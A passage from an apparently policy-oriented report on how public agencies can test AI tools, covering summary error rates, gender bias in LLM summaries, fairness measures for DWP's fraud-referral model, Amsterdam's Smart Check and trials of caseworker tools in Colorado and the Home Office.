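Estimating a rate takes more cases than showing that it is low. The usual formula, for 95% confidence, is

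n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where n is the number of cases, p is the expected error rate and e is the margin either side. For an error rate of about 10% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0004, or about 860 cases. A margin of five points needs only about 140.

These numbers apply separately to each group the agency wants to know about. If the sample of 860 includes 50 interviews in Tigrinya and the tool makes errors in five of them, the estimated error rate for Tigrinya speakers is 10%, give or take about eight points. The agency cannot tell from this whether the tool works as well for them as for everyone else. It would need to add Tigrinya interviews or accept the uncertainty.

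Even a precise error rate does not identify which summaries are wrong. *LLMs In The Public Sector*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, therefore argues that tests before purchase are necessary but that users must also check summaries while they work.

### What tests of official records have found

The most careful public-sector test so far concerns social care in England. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender. Four models summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Since each pair described identical needs, any consistent difference between the summaries came from the models.

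Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more on mental health. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair of summaries, the man had gone into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". A social worker who saw only the summaries could reasonably conclude that the man needed more help.

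Rickman then checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 inventions in about 1.6 million opportunities, so omission was the main cause. The search could not detect other kinds of invented facts.

Both models date from 2024 and the records were no longer than 500 words, so the results may not hold for current models or 50-page transcripts. The study also did not test whether social workers made different decisions. But its method is easy to repeat, and the choice of model matters because the two models differed despite being from the same generation. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, an article on bias in mental health technology that uses the study as an example, calls model selection "itself a clinical decision".

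The method works less well for asylum. Testers could change the claimant's gender in the account of the police visit, but they could not change her nationality without changing the claim. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence because the two versions would not be comparable. The same rule would exclude many of the asylum claims in which gender matters most, so experts would have to mark those directly. A model that omitted the same facts from both versions would pass a gender-swap test, which is another reason to count errors as well as differences.

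In 2026, *TriBench-Ko* also found omission to be a dominant risk. It tested 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false questions covering ten areas of law, including social security. The models judged statements that people had prepared, such as a summary with something missing, so the test measures whether a model can recognise an incomplete summary rather than how often it writes one.

Medical notes are a closer parallel to asylum summaries, because both turn a conversation into an official record. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written notes. Their own audit of 565 notes from three commercial products found at least one verified failure in 31% of them. Two of the products also invented physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

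There is much less evidence on asylum interviews. According to Illingworth, the Home Office has not published its prompt, the form its experts use to mark summaries or the results of its sampling. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an error counted in its figures is a misspelt town or a missing police visit.

### Testing policy search in two parts

A policy search tool can fail in two ways that need different repairs. Suppose a caseworker asks whether a single woman could safely move to another city in her own country. According to the right passage in the country note, she usually could if she had relatives there. The tool might simply answer "yes", either because it found a passage about single men instead and summarised it accurately, or because it found the right passage but left out the condition about relatives.

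To test the search, experts decide in advance which passages answer each question, and testers count how often the tool finds them. To test the writing, testers give the model the right passage and check whether its answer is faithful to it. They then test the whole tool. Suppose it finds the right passage for 180 of 200 questions and answers 171 of those 180 faithfully. Its answers are faithful 95% of the time when the search works, but a caseworker gets a properly supported answer to only 85.5% of all questions.

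Some test questions should have no answer in the country notes, to check whether the tool indicates that the answer is missing. Others should cover recent policy changes. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests general-purpose models on questions that claimants ask about SNAP, the US food stamp programme, using criteria that policy experts have validated. By October 2026 the best model met 77% of the criteria. In the original study, published in June, models did worse on questions about newly changed rules for immigrants, and performed poorly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures. A tool that searches an agency's own documents might do better, but only if those documents are complete and up to date.

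Britain's Government Digital Service similarly uses separate measures for search and answer quality in GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Its criteria include whether an answer sticks to the retrieved guidance and whether it includes all the necessary details. The service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that measured accuracy rose from 76% to 90% and that the remaining inaccurate answers often dealt with only part of the question. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in one pilot.

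The published evidence for the Home Office's policy search tool is weaker. In its pilot, users reported that the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of the 39 people who answered a survey were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. These figures record users' opinions, and a caseworker cannot tell that an answer has left out a passage they have not read. Open Rights Group also points out that the country notes are summaries, so an answer that represents a note accurately can still repeat the note's omissions.

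### When another AI model can do the marking

Expert marking is slow. If two experts each spend 90 minutes per transcript, marking 860 transcripts takes 2,580 hours in total, or well over a year of one person's working time. Many developers therefore use a second AI model to mark the first one's output.

These markers also make mistakes. Vals AI compared its marker with SNAP experts on 124 criteria and found 80.6% agreement. In the published breakdown, the marker passed seven of the 40 criteria that the experts had failed. An agency would care more about those seven than about the 15 the marker wrongly failed, because the errors in those seven would go undetected.

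AI markers are especially bad at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues, who run such a marker themselves, took accurate medical notes, made a faulty copy of each by adding, altering or removing a fact, and tested whether eight versions of an AI marker scored the faulty copy lower. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The eight versions were right between 79% and 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 50% and 63% when it was an omission. This is probably because a marker can check an invented fact against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. The markers ran without extended reasoning to keep costs realistic, so more expensive ones might do better.

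Rewording the instructions and averaging several votes hardly helped. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one, the method that suits human experts, worked better. The more sensitive of two markers that used this method flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6% of notes without one. It still missed most of the faulty notes, and did particularly badly when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

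*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) describes software that learns from clinicians' old summaries which sentences they usually include, then flags important ones that an AI summary leaves out. In a test on 5,000 hospital admissions, it cost between 3 and 13 US cents per summary. An asylum agency could try this if it had a good archive of summaries written by caseworkers. But if caseworkers had routinely left out visits to relatives, the software would learn to treat such visits as unimportant.

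AI markers are useful for comparing two prompts during development, looking for invented content and choosing which summaries an expert should read next. An agency should not rely on one alone to show that omissions are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries have a material omission, and the agency uses a marker that performs like the more sensitive one above. The marker would flag 37 of the faulty summaries and 56 of the good ones. From these 93 flags, the agency would conclude that about 9% of summaries were faulty, which is close to the true 10% only by luck. Most of the flags would be wrong, and 63 faulty summaries would have passed.

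To check a marker, experts mark several hundred of the same summaries without seeing its results, and testers plant some extra omissions. They then work out the share of faulty summaries it flags and the share of good ones it flags by mistake, separately for each kind of error. With those two rates an agency can correct the overall figure:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

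In the example, that is (9.3 − 6.2) ÷ (36.9 − 6.2), or about 10%. The correction works only if both rates come from similar material. Fox and colleagues found that none of the cut-offs they had set on test notes carried over to real notes from commercial products. An asylum agency would therefore have to measure its marker on asylum interviews, and do so again whenever the marker changed.

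## Testing fraud-referral models for unequal treatment

Experts can check a summary against its transcript, but a single fraud referral is hard to assess because even a good model will flag many genuine requests. Testers can instead examine thousands of referrals to see whether mistakes affect some groups more than others. DWP did this for its Universal Credit Advances model and published the results in July 2025.

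Some agencies have never tested their models for unequal treatment. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. DWP did more than either, although its conclusions are more reassuring than its numbers justify.

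### DWP's two measures

DWP analysed requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, counting each claimant once. For each group, it calculated two percentages. The referral rate is the share of scored requests that the model rated high risk. The correct-referral rate, DWP's version of precision, is the share of those high-risk requests that a caseworker then refused.

DWP then compared each group with the largest group of the same kind, such as UK nationals for nationality:

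relative likelihood = percentage for the group ÷ percentage for the comparison group

If the model refers 2% of one group's requests and 1% of the comparison group's, the relative likelihood of referral is 2. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the relative likelihood is below 0.80 or above 1.25. It also checks whether chance alone could explain the difference.

Finally, DWP checks whether the two relative likelihoods are consistent, which it takes to mean that both are above 1 or both are below 1. DWP reasons that the model may reasonably refer a group more often if there is more fraud among that group's requests.

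| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | DWP's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
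| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

DWP advises caution about the result for the oldest group, which made up only 0.1% of requests. People that age can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from tax credits, so they are unusual claimants. The small sample makes the figure of 49 imprecise, but the difference is statistically significant.

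The same figure implies that the model refers at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44 (100 ÷ 49.24), because it can't refer more than 100% of the oldest group. DWP has not published this limit.

### How many genuine requests the model stops

DWP published only ratios, so nobody outside can tell how many genuine claimants the model stopped. A made-up example gives an idea. Suppose the model refers 1% of requests from each comparison group, and caseworkers refuse 30% of those referrals. If every refusal is right, DWP's ratios produce these numbers for every 100,000 requests:

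| Group | Referred | Refused | Genuine requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2,270 | 661 | 1,609 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2,800 | 487 | 2,313 |
| Couples | 830 | 60 | 770 |
| Reported an illness | 370 | 61 | 309 |

About 30% of the model's referrals are correct for both UK and non-UK nationals, but it stops genuine requests from non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often as those from UK nationals. The 30% is invented, but the ratio hardly depends on it. The ratio would be 2.3 if 10% of UK referrals were correct and 2.4 if 60% were.

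DWP called the result for couples good because both figures were below 1, but a referral of a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant. In the example, 93% of the couples referred had done nothing wrong, and the model stopped genuine couples more often than genuine single claimants, even though it referred couples less often overall. That comparison depends on the assumption that 30% of referrals of single claimants were correct. If fewer than about 21% were correct, the model would stop genuine couples less often than genuine single claimants. DWP could settle the matter by publishing the actual rates.

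Like couples, claimants who reported an illness have both figures below 1, but they benefit because the model stops their genuine requests less than half as often as other people's. Both groups get the same result under DWP's consistency rule because it checks only the direction of the two figures, not their size.

Couples can have a lower correct-referral rate than single claimants even if the model scores both groups accurately. Suppose it refers everyone whose risk of fraud is above 5%. If most of the single claimants it refers have a risk of 40%, and most of the couples a risk of 7%, a larger share of the referrals of single claimants will be correct. DWP would need to compare the correct-referral rates of couples and single claimants with similar scores to tell whether this explains the difference.

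### Why fairness measures conflict

A tester could reasonably want the model to treat groups equally in any of four ways:

- It refers the same share of each group.
- The same share of each group's referrals is correct (equal precision).
- It stops the same share of each group's genuine requests (equal false positive rates).
- It catches the same share of each group's frauds.

An imperfect model usually can't catch the same share of frauds in each group, have the same share of its referrals turn out correct, and refer the same share of genuine requests, all at once. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 requests, with 200 frauds in the first group and 400 in the second. In each group, the model catches half the frauds and 25% of its referrals are correct. It therefore refers 400 requests from the first group, of which 300 are genuine, and 800 from the second, of which 600 are genuine. That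 is about 3% of the first group's genuine requests and 6% of the second's. The agency could equalise these rates by requiring a higher score to refer anyone in the second group, but the model would then catch a smaller share of that group's frauds.

So the result for non-UK nationals has two possible explanations. Fraud may be more than twice as common among requests recorded as coming from non-UK nationals, perhaps because fraudsters use false identities. Or the model may refer those requests too readily and miss more fraud among UK nationals. The published ratios are consistent with both explanations, and they count only fraud that the model flagged.

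Random checks within each group would help decide between these explanations. The department's top civil servant told MPs in a letter that DWP doesn't have a formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Its control referrals could provide some of the evidence if DWP checked enough of them in each group and published the results.

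### What a refusal proves, and whom the test leaves out

Because DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, caseworkers' mistakes can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose caseworkers refuse 291 of 1,000 non-UK nationals referred to them, but 91 of those refused were genuine claimants who could not find the right documents in time. DWP would record 29% of the referrals as correct, when the true figure was 20%. If the 30% recorded for UK nationals was right, the relative likelihood should be 0.67 instead of 0.97, and DWP would have to call the difference notable.

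The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that referred claimants must find and provide more evidence, and that this burden falls disproportionately on groups the model refers too often. DWP pauses payment until a caseworker has responded. Hiding the model's score from caseworkers cannot prevent refusals caused by their own prejudice. DWP also feeds the outcomes back into the model, so wrongful refusals can affect its later scores.

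The test also leaves out most of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, which include age, disability, race and sex. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer equality questions, and DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant group has responded. Too few of the claimants whom the model referred had answered, so DWP could test only age, which it knows because every claimant gives a date of birth.

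DWP says its figures for couples, illness and nationality cannot be used as proxies for marriage, disability or any other protected characteristic. This is fair for couples, who may not be married, and for illness, which may not amount to a disability. It is less convincing for nationality, because section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race.

### The dispute over the results

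DWP had already analysed the model in February 2024. It did not publish the results because it thought doing so would make the model less effective against fraud, but it later released a redacted version to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the 11-page document. DWP had found statistically significant differences in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it tested (age, disability, marital status and nationality), but concluded that these raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment".

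The redactions hid which ages and nationalities were affected, and whether the model wrongly singled out disabled people more or less often than others. The 2025 figures suggest that hiding the disability result did not help DWP, because the model referred people who reported an illness only about a third as often as those who did not.

After the 2025 assessment, DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it. It argues that doing nothing would leave public money open to theft, while checking everybody would burden every genuine claimant. It also notes that the model performs better than random checks, the median delay is one day, the caseworker makes the final decision, and a claimant who is refused can ask again.

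The case for targeting is strong but limited, and caseworker review does not resolve the complaint about unequal referrals. A caseworker who approves a genuine request corrects the model's mistake only after the claimant has waited and perhaps looked for documents. The median wait is also a poor guide to the worst delays, since almost half of the approved claimants could have waited longer than a day, and it excludes anyone a caseworker wrongly refused.

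Over three years, caseworkers refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which DWP says saved less than £5 million. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project says this "raises questions about the proportionality of that tool". If 30% of referrals were correct, the model would have stopped about 16,000 genuine requests to find those 7,000. Whether that is too many depends partly on how long people waited and what caseworkers asked them for.

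Trendall also reports a different objection from Amnesty International, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used the lack of data to excuse itself from its legal duty. DWP has a good statistical reason for its 70% rule, because people who answer equality questions may differ from those who don't. But the rule only stops DWP from publishing a misleading answer, and doesn't provide any evidence that the model treats women or ethnic minorities fairly.

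IMA, the monitor of EU citizens' rights, was more reassured and closed its inquiry in August 2026. It concluded that the model put EU citizens with protected rights at no greater risk of disadvantage, relying partly on classified information showing that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But a model can still produce unequal results without using nationality. One that gave weight to a short UK address history, for instance, would flag many recent migrants. EU citizens may fare better than other non-UK nationals, but DWP has not published separate figures for them.

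MPs have not obtained much more detail. In July 2025 an MP asked whether DWP collected data on false positives. The minister's answer, published by UK Parliament, referred to the fairness assessment, which does not include the number of false positives. In October 2026 another MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, but DWP's reply, also published by UK Parliament, did not provide them.

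### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model. Its Smart Check scored applications for social assistance and sent suspicious ones to an employee for investigation. It used 15 data points and learned from past cases, according to the Dutch algorithm register on overheid.nl.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* follows the project over five years, during which it cost hundreds of thousands of euros. The city chose a type of model that people could explain, hired consultants and sought advice from a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the developers reweighted the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others so that the skewed history of investigations would affect the model less.

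Amsterdam piloted the model on live applications from April to August 2023. The city wanted to find more unlawful applications, flag fewer genuine ones and reduce bias. Its own evaluation, summarised on openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not establish whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the model was biased and no more effective than caseworkers. The remaining biases included one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city dropped the project.

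The two accounts differ on how well the model worked, but both give the city a reason to stop. The city had set out to show that the model reduced bias, and even by the city's own interpretation, the pilot had not shown this.

Short pilots often produce inconclusive results. Suppose a model scores 300 genuine applications from women and 300 from men, and flags 36 of the women (12%) and 27 of the men (9%). It flags women a third more often, which is outside DWP's band. But the margin of error on the three-point difference is about five points either way, so the true difference could be zero. The city would need about 1,600 genuine applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference.

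Amsterdam also set its model a harder test than DWP did. It compared Smart Check with its existing way of choosing applications to investigate, whereas DWP reports that its model beats a control sample. A model can easily beat chance and still be no better than experienced staff. DWP could not make quite the same comparison, because it had previously required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance.

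### Choosing the measure and the comparison group

Testers should use the share of genuine requests that the model stops in each group as the main measure, because it shows what happens to people who have done nothing wrong. They should publish it with the correct-referral rate and the underlying counts. They also need to estimate how common fraud is in each group to tell whether a gap between groups reflects real differences in fraud or a fault in the model.

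DWP will soon face this choice again with the Targeted Case Review model that IBTimes UK described. DWP currently selects claims for these reviews using simple rules or at random, and people with certain protected characteristics are overrepresented. According to the National Audit Office, DWP says that errors are probably more common in those groups and that targeting is justified because it finds more error. That argument would be stronger with figures for each group, including how many people with correct claims were reviewed.

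The choice of comparison group can change whether a difference counts as notable. The model refers people aged 45 to 54 at 1.35 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, which is a notable difference. But that is 0.81 times the rate for people aged 16 to 24 (1.35 ÷ 1.67), which DWP would not call notable. DWP uses the largest group for comparison because that makes the estimates more stable, which is sensible, but publishing the rate for every group would let readers make any comparison they wanted.

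Broad groups can also hide large differences within them. The figure of 2.27 for non-UK nationals could mean that the model refers every nationality about 2.3 times as often as UK nationals, or that it refers most of them 1.3 times as often and a fifth of them about six times as often. Testers should split a group wherever there are enough cases, and combine several years of data where there are not.

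### Missing data, retraining and stopping

An agency with too few answers to its equality questions could contact a random sample of the people who did not answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 referred claimants have given their sex, and 360 of them are women. The total number of women could be from 360 to 760. If the agency reaches 200 of the other 400 and finds that half are women, it can estimate a total of about 560. Claimants may be reluctant to tell a fraud team about their ethnicity or health, so a separate research team should ask the questions and keep the answers from caseworkers.

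Retraining is worthwhile when better data could fix a model's fault. DWP retrains its model after a significant drop in performance or when a fairness assessment finds disparities, but it has not published how large a disparity must be to trigger retraining. It should set that threshold in advance. A model retrained on caseworkers' refusals could repeat their mistakes, so where possible DWP should use cases that a second caseworker has fully reviewed. In Amsterdam, a model looked fairer after developers adjusted it but was still biased on live cases, so an agency has to repeat the whole test after retraining.

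Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for DWP to pause any model with unexplained disparities. This rule would stop nearly all models if it applied to every small difference, because large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant. It is more reasonable for large disparities. A model that stops genuine requests from people aged 55 to 65 about three times as often as those from people aged 35 to 44, and whose referrals of the older group are much less likely to be correct, imposes a burden on that group that DWP has not justified.

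The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says it is difficult to decide whether to abandon such models. Weerts points out that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and suggests that preventing fraud in the first place might be better. An agency that goes ahead should start with a limited pilot and set a date by which the model must pass its fairness tests. If the model fails, or the agency still can't tell whether it is fair, the agency should switch the model off while gathering more evidence.

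## Testing caseworkers and the tool together

A fair referral model or an accurate summary helps only if caseworkers decide claims better or faster with it. Suppose caseworkers make sound decisions in 85% of asylum claims without summaries, and the agency then gives them a tool whose summaries are accurate 94% of the time. With an accurate summary, 86% of their decisions are sound, because they would have remembered most of the material facts anyway. With a faulty summary, the share falls to 60%, because some caseworkers rely on it. Overall, about 84% of decisions are now sound (0.94 × 86 + 0.06 × 60 = 84.4), slightly fewer than without the tool.

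The agency would learn only the 94% figure from testing the tool alone. To learn the other figures, it has to compare caseworkers who use the tool with caseworkers who don't, on similar claims. Colorado did this for its question-drafting tool, and the Home Office made a looser comparison for its two asylum tools.

### The Colorado trial

Magesh and colleagues worked with eight Colorado adjudicators, whom the state chose partly for their interest and availability. The researchers drew 200 past claims at random from 94,279 in which the worker had quit, leaving out any that the eight had originally handled. For each claim, an adjudicator drafted follow-up questions or decided none were needed.

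The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool. The adjudicators then switched every week and handled ten claims a week. Switching let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the tool. Comparing separate groups would have required far more than eight adjudicators because adjudicators vary so much. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. This should have produced 800 drafts, but the total was 788 because one adjudicator was promoted and left some claims unfinished.

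Six people from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim. They judged which draft would be better to send, without knowing who or what had written either one. They made 1,598 comparisons, some of which included drafts that the tool had written alone or the questions that the state had sent when it first handled the claim.

All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved them time, and the software recorded an average saving of four seconds per draft. If the tool had no effect on speed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 80% of the time (p = 0.8). The tool seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick, but on complex claims, editing took up the time it had saved.

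Assisted drafts were slightly longer, with 4.3 questions on average instead of 3.8, but they were not measurably better.

| Drafts compared | Markers' preference | Comparisons | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool, adjudicator without | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Tool alone, original questions | Tool 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator without tool, original questions | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
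| Adjudicator with tool, tool alone | Adjudicator with tool | 202 | Below 0.001 |

The tool's unaided drafts tended to beat the original questions, although the evidence is weaker than the paper implies when it says that the system "significantly outperformed historical baselines". The third row of the table matters more to anyone planning a trial, because it shows that adjudicators working without the tool also beat the original questions by a wide margin. If Colorado had given the tool to all eight adjudicators and compared their drafts with the original questions, it would probably have seen a large improvement and credited the tool.

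Magesh and colleagues suggest three reasons why the tool did not help these adjudicators. The adjudicators may have been more expert than the people who originally handled the claims. They also worked in easier conditions, with no backlog and with all the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them, a pattern known as the Hawthorne effect.

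Each of these would have improved drafts in both conditions, so comparing the two conditions is fair. But a tool can add little to the work of careful experts with plenty of time. The researchers expect the tool to help more in practice, especially when an agency has to hire many inexperienced people at once. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The weekly switching could also have hidden some of the benefit, because an adjudicator who learns a good question from the tool one week can ask it without the tool the next. And with only eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

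The strongest sign that the tool might help weaker staff comes from two of the eight adjudicators, who said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool, and markers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unassisted ones (p < 0.001, 96 comparisons). Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. That would matter to claimants, whose benefits should not depend on which adjudicator they get. However, the researchers grouped adjudicators by answers they gave after using the tool, and with only two people it is hard to separate the tool's effect from individual habits. The two may not have been novices either, since the eight were relatively experienced.

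The researchers also looked for over-reliance and found little evidence of it. Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged 22% of the time and almost never discarded it, and their edits improved it. But the researchers didn't test whether adjudicators would notice a deliberately bad draft. If the draft left out a question about the care worker's remark on unsafe staffing, an adjudicator could carefully edit all the other questions and still fail to ask about it.

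The trial measured the quality of questions, so it's unknown whether better questions would have led to better decisions, fewer rounds of letters or fewer appeals. It is still the most careful test of a generative tool in benefits casework described here. The disappointing average result didn't harm the state, and the project has since won a national award, which RegLab (2026), the Stanford group behind the project, credits to the evaluation.

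### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office ran its pilots in 2024. Each took place in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
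| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Interviews | 11 | 10 |

ACS cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. APS saved 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 when caseworkers wrote the decision.

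These figures rely on caseworkers' own records, whereas Colorado's software timed people automatically. Half of Colorado's adjudicators believed the tool saved them time when the average saving was close to zero, so self-reported savings deserve some caution. But a summary of a 50-page transcript could easily save more time than a draft questionnaire, and at least part of the Home Office's saving is probably real. The evaluation does not mention random allocation, so keener or faster caseworkers may have ended up with the tools. The two APS groups did have a similar mix of nationalities and grounds for asylum, so one group is less likely to have had easier claims.

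Reviewers assessed a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. A similar share passed in both groups, but the evaluation doesn't report the shares or the number of decisions reviewed. Its conclusion that ACS "did not impact on decision quality" is too strong for a small sample.

Reviewers did not link any failed decision to the summary tool, but they may have missed a link. If a refusal letter doesn't mention the police visit, the caseworker may have forgotten the visit or the summary may have left it out. A reviewer would have to compare the letter with both the summary and the transcript to tell which.

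The pilot's biggest gap is that it did not test whether caseworkers catch faulty summaries. Technical specialists checked every summary first and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. This was right for live claims, but it meant that caseworkers never saw those summaries. The 23-minute figure also leaves out the specialists' time and any time a caseworker would have lost to a faulty summary. Since the rollout, faulty summaries can reach caseworkers, because specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026, according to Open Rights Group.

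If the 334 logged cases were the 91% that remained, the specialists removed about 33 summaries. The Home Office could have kept these to test other caseworkers once the claims had closed, when a missed error would not have harmed any claimant. Faults the tool has produced make better test material than invented ones.

The pilots examined over-reliance only through interviews. None of the ACS users interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But caseworkers who don't know that a summary left out a fact can't tell an interviewer whether the omission affected their decision.

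The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small, that the units were not representative and that people who chose to respond may have differed from those who didn't. It recommended a full evaluation after rollout.

### How many cases a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on the smallest change that the agency wants to detect. Suppose 85% of decisions are sound without the tool, and the agency wants to know if that falls to 80%. The usual formula is

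n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of cases in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of sound decisions. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The answer is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 cases in each group.

The ACS pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Even if reviewers had marked all of them, the pilot could reliably have detected only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more, such as a fall from 85% to 73%. For APS, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about ten points. If reviewers marked only 50 decisions from each group, the fall would have to be about 24 points to be detected reliably.

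The same problem applies when a trial finds no difference between the groups. If 85% of decisions in both ACS groups had been sound, the tool could still have lowered the true rate by up to eight percentage points. A fall of that size would mean 800 more unsound decisions in 10,000 claims. An agency should therefore decide in advance how large a fall it could tolerate, and require the trial to rule out a larger one.

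The formula assumes that cases are independent, but decisions by the same caseworker tend to resemble each other. Suppose 5% of the variation in quality comes from differences between caseworkers, and each one handles 20 cases. If the agency gives the tool to some caseworkers and not others, it needs 1.95 times as many cases (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 1,750 in each group. Having every caseworker alternate between working with and without the tool, as in Colorado, avoids most of this increase.

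Using the same claims in both conditions can further reduce the number of decisions needed, because both conditions then include the same hard claims. Suppose two caseworkers, one with the tool and one without, decide each claim, and only the unassisted decision is sound in 10% of claims and only the assisted one in 5%. Detecting the same five-point fall then takes about 470 claims, or 940 decisions instead of 1,800. This works only with closed claims, since an agency can't issue two decisions to one claimant.

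### Deciding what counts as a better decision

The 85% baseline is invented, and the real one depends on which decisions the agency counts as sound. In 2024, 52% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's standards, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. The department has since published results from a newer scale of one to five, on which it counts scores of one to four as correct. By that measure only 6% of decisions are incorrect, according to Thoughts on Immigration's *A quick one from me on the stats*.

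A trial would need about 1,560 cases in each group to detect a five-point fall from 52%, but only about 480 to detect one from 94% on the newer measure. However, the newer measure could miss the harm that a summary tool is likely to cause. A decision that scores three still counts as correct, although it contains a significant error, which can include a serious omission. If a faulty summary led a caseworker to overlook the police visit, her decision might drop from a one to a three without affecting the headline figure. A trial of the summary tool should count missed or misstated material facts as well as correct decisions.

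HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests successful appeals as an indirect measure of wrongful refusals. However, the share of rejected applicants who win on appeal can stay the same while wrongful refusals rise. In the guidance's invented example, officers who use a fraud-flagging tool reject 10% of about 20,000 grant applications, and officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. The same share of rejected applicants appeal and win in both groups. The guidance cites this as a sign that the tool did not cause more rejections of legitimate applications. But if that share were 10%, there would be 200 proven wrongful rejections with the tool and 100 without it. The agency should compare successful appeals as a share of all applications, although this will still miss people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

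The agency also needs to fix its main outcome and its pass mark in writing before the trial starts. If a tool has no effect and the team tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The pass mark matters just as much. In February 2026 the minister Alex Norris told MPs, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that the Home Office had delayed publishing its decision quality data while it reviewed "the methodology and thresholds". An agency can have good reasons to revise a measure, but it should do so before it sees the trial's results. Fixing the plan takes a few days of staff time. The bigger difficulty is political, because managers lose the chance to promote whichever result turns out best.

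### A trial for an agency with a backlog

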